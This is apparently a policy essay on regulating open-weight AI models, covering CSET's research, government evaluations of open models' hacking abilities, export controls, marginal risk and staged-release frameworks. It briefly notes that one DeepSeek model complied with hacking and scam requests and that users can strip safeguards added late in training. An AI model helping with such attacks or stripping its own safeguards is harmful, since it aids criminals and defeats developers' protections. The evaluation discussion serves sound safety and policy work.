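If researchers mainly need probabilities, internal states and more control over training, developers could provide these through an API without releasing their models. This is technically plausible. OpenAI's original GPT-3 service gave users more detailed probabilities than Michaelov and colleagues have found in any current closed model. The US National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers read the internal states of open models that run on its computers, and a company could build something similar for a closed model.

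Miller and colleagues agree that this could work in theory, but warn of the risk to trade secrets. That risk explains why companies have not offered deeper access, but does not show they could not. A company might accept the risk for a small group of vetted researchers, especially if a government paid for the service or required it.

CSET's other reply is that an API makes researchers dependent on the company, which can change the terms in the middle of a project. Events since the brief came out have strengthened this point. OpenAI is winding down self-serve fine-tuning, and in July 2026 it cut off some existing customers early by refusing new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on December 11, 2026. On January 14, 2027, it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 along with their fine-tuned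 versions, a date it announced three months in advance. However, OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep using a retired model.

Other leading developers handle fine-tuning differently. In spring 2026, Anthropic's API did not offer it, though customers could ask about it, according to the company's *Glossary*. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) records that Amazon opened one of Anthropic's smaller models to fine-tuning in November 2024.

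Google is moving in the opposite direction from OpenAI. On November 20, 2026, it made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Its November announcements of three newer Gemini 4 models don't mention this option. Google Cloud also offers preference-based and reinforcement fine-tuning for some Gemini models, and users can write the program that scores the model's answers. Researchers therefore have real control over what a model learns, but Google still chooses the training algorithm and runs the finished model on its own platform.

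A more generous API could therefore replace some uses of open weights, particularly fine-tuning and some examination of the model. It would help less with running a compressed model on a phone, which requires a copy of the compressed model. The company would also still control how long an experiment could be repeated, unless it committed to keeping old versions available.

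## What does CSET's work contribute to the dispute over regulating open weights?

When Miller published his post in March 2024, the US government was deciding whether to restrict the release of model weights. In late 2026 it still has no such rule, but the models have changed a great deal. Miller advised policymakers not to assume that open models would always lag far behind closed ones. He also thought that most of the open ecosystem was in the United States and allied countries. Later measurements can test both judgements.

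### How far open models lag

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) puts the gap at four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on other organisations' data.

AISI has also measured the gap in hacking skills. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, for which it gave models 70 short security tasks, the hardest of which call for ten years' experience, and had them attack simulated computer networks. The most capable open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI (also called Zhipu) released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months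 earlier, and about as well on the networks as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

The lag can be measured this way only for levels of ability that an open model has already reached. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI could not tell from its July results how soon an open model would match them.

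An early indication came from Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026, publishing the weights later that month. AISI tested it jointly with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so this does not show that the model could break into a well-protected company. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The leading models ran an attacker's own code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

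Miller's warning has held up well. By mid-2026, open models trailed the best closed models in hacking skills by only four to seven months, so anyone counting on a lag of a year or more would have been wrong. Open models have not caught up, but Miller did not predict that they would. The lag gives defenders a short time to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before criminals get similar capabilities without safeguards.

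### Where open models come from

Miller's view of the open ecosystem has held up less well, although CSET named DeepSeek in 2024 as a foreign developer of capable open models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have published more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, more than for any other family, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on it. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, CAISI observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open models. Dunivin's count of scientific papers supports the same conclusion.

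Some of the ecosystem is still American, including Hugging Face. Miller had suggested that the ecosystem's location might help the United States benefit more than its adversaries and shape international norms, but Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, now makes a similar argument for China. Zhang expects countries that build on Chinese models to also accept Chinese technical standards. Both arguments are plausible, but a government can use a foreign model without adopting the rules of the country it came from.

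Miller returned to the subject after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. He and John Bansemer, the director of CSET's CyberAI Project, wrote an essay for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London research institute. R1 performed nearly as well as the top American closed models and cost much less to develop. According to CSET, Bansemer and Miller thought that US export controls on chips had pushed DeepSeek to manage memory more efficiently and to train on synthetic (computer-generated) data, and that the shortage of computing power had therefore probably prompted some of the company's innovations.

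In 2024, Miller worried that Chinese developers could get around the controls by adapting American open models. The essay adds that the controls may encourage Chinese companies to become more efficient. This is hard to test, because nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with more chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Export controls explain only part of the gap, because China's biggest technology companies also invest far less. Cheung and Wang report that these companies together put under $40 billion into AI in 2025, compared with $350 billion or more from the four biggest American ones.

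### What governments have done since 2024

NTIA's July 2024 report advised the US government to monitor open models and be ready to act if the evidence of risk grew. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule requiring export licences for the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan left the choice between open and closed release to developers and told federal agencies to support open models.

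In 2026 the government turned to regulating the most capable closed models. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

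In August the White House was completing a voluntary scheme for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Three unnamed people familiar with it told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*) that it would not apply to open models, and they did not limit the exemption to American ones. Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*) wrote that in mid-October the government had still not published the scheme and that it was unclear which models it covered.

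On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, meaning Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The rule may slow the training of future Chinese models, but it does not affect weights that are already public.

American policy has been stricter on closed models than on open ones, even though developers can withdraw only the closed ones after release. That makes sense while closed models are much more capable, but becomes harder to justify as the gap narrows.

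China's government promotes open weights, partly to compensate for its shortage of computing power. Chinese scholars have proposed a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would undergo security reviews, and the most sensitive models would have little or no release. As of August 2026 the proposal was not law, though the Ministry of Commerce had discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

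### Marginal risk

Much of the dispute depends on marginal risk, the risk that releasing a model adds. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposed assessing this risk, which means comparing what a malicious person could do with the new model to what they could do with alternatives, such as a search engine or an older open model.

How much risk an open model adds depends on which alternatives it is compared with. A closed model may be as capable, but its developer can watch for abuse and block users, so releasing the open model still adds risk. The release adds much less if an equally capable open model is already available. An American company could therefore defend a new open model by pointing to Kimi K3, and Moonshot could later defend a slightly stronger one by pointing to the American model.

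Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases of this kind can add up to a large one. Suppose the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, and a regulator permits any release that raises the current chance by no more than a tenth. After ten releases that each raise it by a full tenth, the chance is about 2.6 in 1,000 (1.1¹⁰ times the original), although every release met the standard.

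A regulator could avoid this by measuring every release against the same starting point, or by capping the total risk. But the total includes risk from earlier releases that nobody can undo, so once the total reached the cap, the regulator would have to block even a model that added very little risk. Marginal risk is also hard to use because regulators lack reliable estimates of the probabilities.

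### Leaving release free

R Street, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, argues that restricting access to a model does not stop others from gaining the same capabilities. The main example in its *Model Panic* is Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws. Within weeks, two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results on the same software by running several older open models in parallel.

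This shows that skilled people can get more from open models than tests of a single model suggest. But the firms were searching software in which Mythos had already found flaws, which is easier than searching software that may have none. Kimi K3's results suggest that, in July, open models could not simply replace the best closed ones. And a restriction that fails after a few months may still give defenders time to make repairs.

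R Street also argues that restrictions drive users to competitors. The two Anthropic models were unavailable for 18 days in June, and GLM-5.2, which is free to download and much cheaper to use, came out the day after they went offline. A business abroad has good reason to avoid a product that the US government can switch off. R Street accepts that open models carry risks, such as tampering, but prefers voluntary federal guidelines and better tools for checking models.

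CSET's 2025 brief strengthens the case for free release by showing which kinds of research a ban on publishing weights would obstruct. Scientists need the weights to compress a model, combine it with another or study its internal workings in detail. The brief does not estimate how much harm a ban or narrower rules would prevent, so it cannot show that free release is a better policy than either.

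### Testing and restricting Chinese models

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, has republished part of *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article one of its researchers wrote for Just Security. The researcher opposes both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and argues that the government should instead gather evidence about the models while acting directly against the companies that develop them. The article accuses those companies of using smuggled American chips, evading export controls through data centres abroad and training their models on the outputs of American ones.

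The article's most concrete evidence is that one DeepSeek model complied every time CAISI asked it for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly every request. This is a good reason to test a model before putting it into a product, but a weaker reason to restrict models by country, because people can remove the safeguards from American open models. A US restriction would also do little to stop a criminal abroad who has already downloaded the weights.

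CSET's findings suggest that losing Chinese models would harm science less than losing all open models. The techniques in the brief do not depend on one company's product, so a team studying pruning can use an American or French model instead of Qwen. But the harm would depend on how good the alternatives were, and the brief covers too few papers on Chinese models to estimate it. The harm would also extend beyond China, since Dunivin's data show that researchers with no observed link to China use Chinese open models too.

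### Managing risk before release

A third approach is to make a model safer before publishing it and to withhold the weights if the remaining risk is too high. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 problems that researchers need to solve for this approach to work. It does not address questions of law and governance.

Casper and colleagues found that people can usually undo safeguards added at the end of training. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data appears to last longer, because the model never learns it. In one study, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. A user can also give the model the missing information later, in a textbook for example, and nobody yet knows whether filtering can remove hacking skills without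 also removing those that defenders need.

In November 2026, Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.2, turned this kind of research into a procedure. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish a green-zone model, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should hold back a red-zone model. They have to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could make it do after altering it, and should also consider whether risk has built up over successive releases.

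Z.AI used a staged release for its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026. Selected security partners tested the model before other users got access, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a commercial developer of open models can delay publication. It is weaker evidence of whether the developer would withhold a valuable model permanently, because the company judges its own product. The framework also relies on an overall judgement with no numerical thresholds, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

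The 2025 brief is particularly useful for working out how each stage of a release would affect research. While a model is available only through an API, scientists can prompt it and perhaps fine-tune it in limited ways, but they cannot compress it or measure how it runs on their own devices. Letting approved researchers download the weights would permit all seven uses that CSET found, but only for them. If filtering the training data removes ordinary biology or chemistry along with the dangerous material, the model may be a worse starting point for the kind of scientific fine-tuning in CSET's sample.

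Casper and colleagues' citation of the brief is also a documented example of CSET's influence. They cite it, along with seven other works, for the point that wide access without central control supports research and spreads power more broadly. They do not use it to estimate risk or choose between safeguards.

### Export controls at chosen points

Khawam argues that export controls can reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right "chokepoints". Developers lose control of the weights once they publish them, and a licence requirement cannot retrieve the copies. Before publication, the government can still control access to the chips that developers need for training, which is the aim of the November rule on remote access.

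CSET's work suggests two limits to chip controls. First, a shortage of chips may encourage companies to use them more efficiently, a possibility Bansemer and Miller raised. Second, adapting a published model takes far less computing power than training a new one. Most of the open models in the 2025 brief have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and Miller and colleagues note that models of this size can probably run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop people from misusing such models or doing research with them.

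The largest open models need much more equipment. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run China's most advanced models on a threatening scale. Zhipu benefits from that view, and a well-funded criminal group or a government could still afford the equipment. The expense also keeps many university researchers from retraining these models.

A restriction limited to the largest and most capable open models might spare most of the research that CSET documented. It would still hinder some research, because researchers make smaller models from larger ones. Casper and colleagues also credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting outsiders study the safety of a model close to the frontier. CSET chose its models before R1 came out, so the brief cannot show how much research now depends on models like it.
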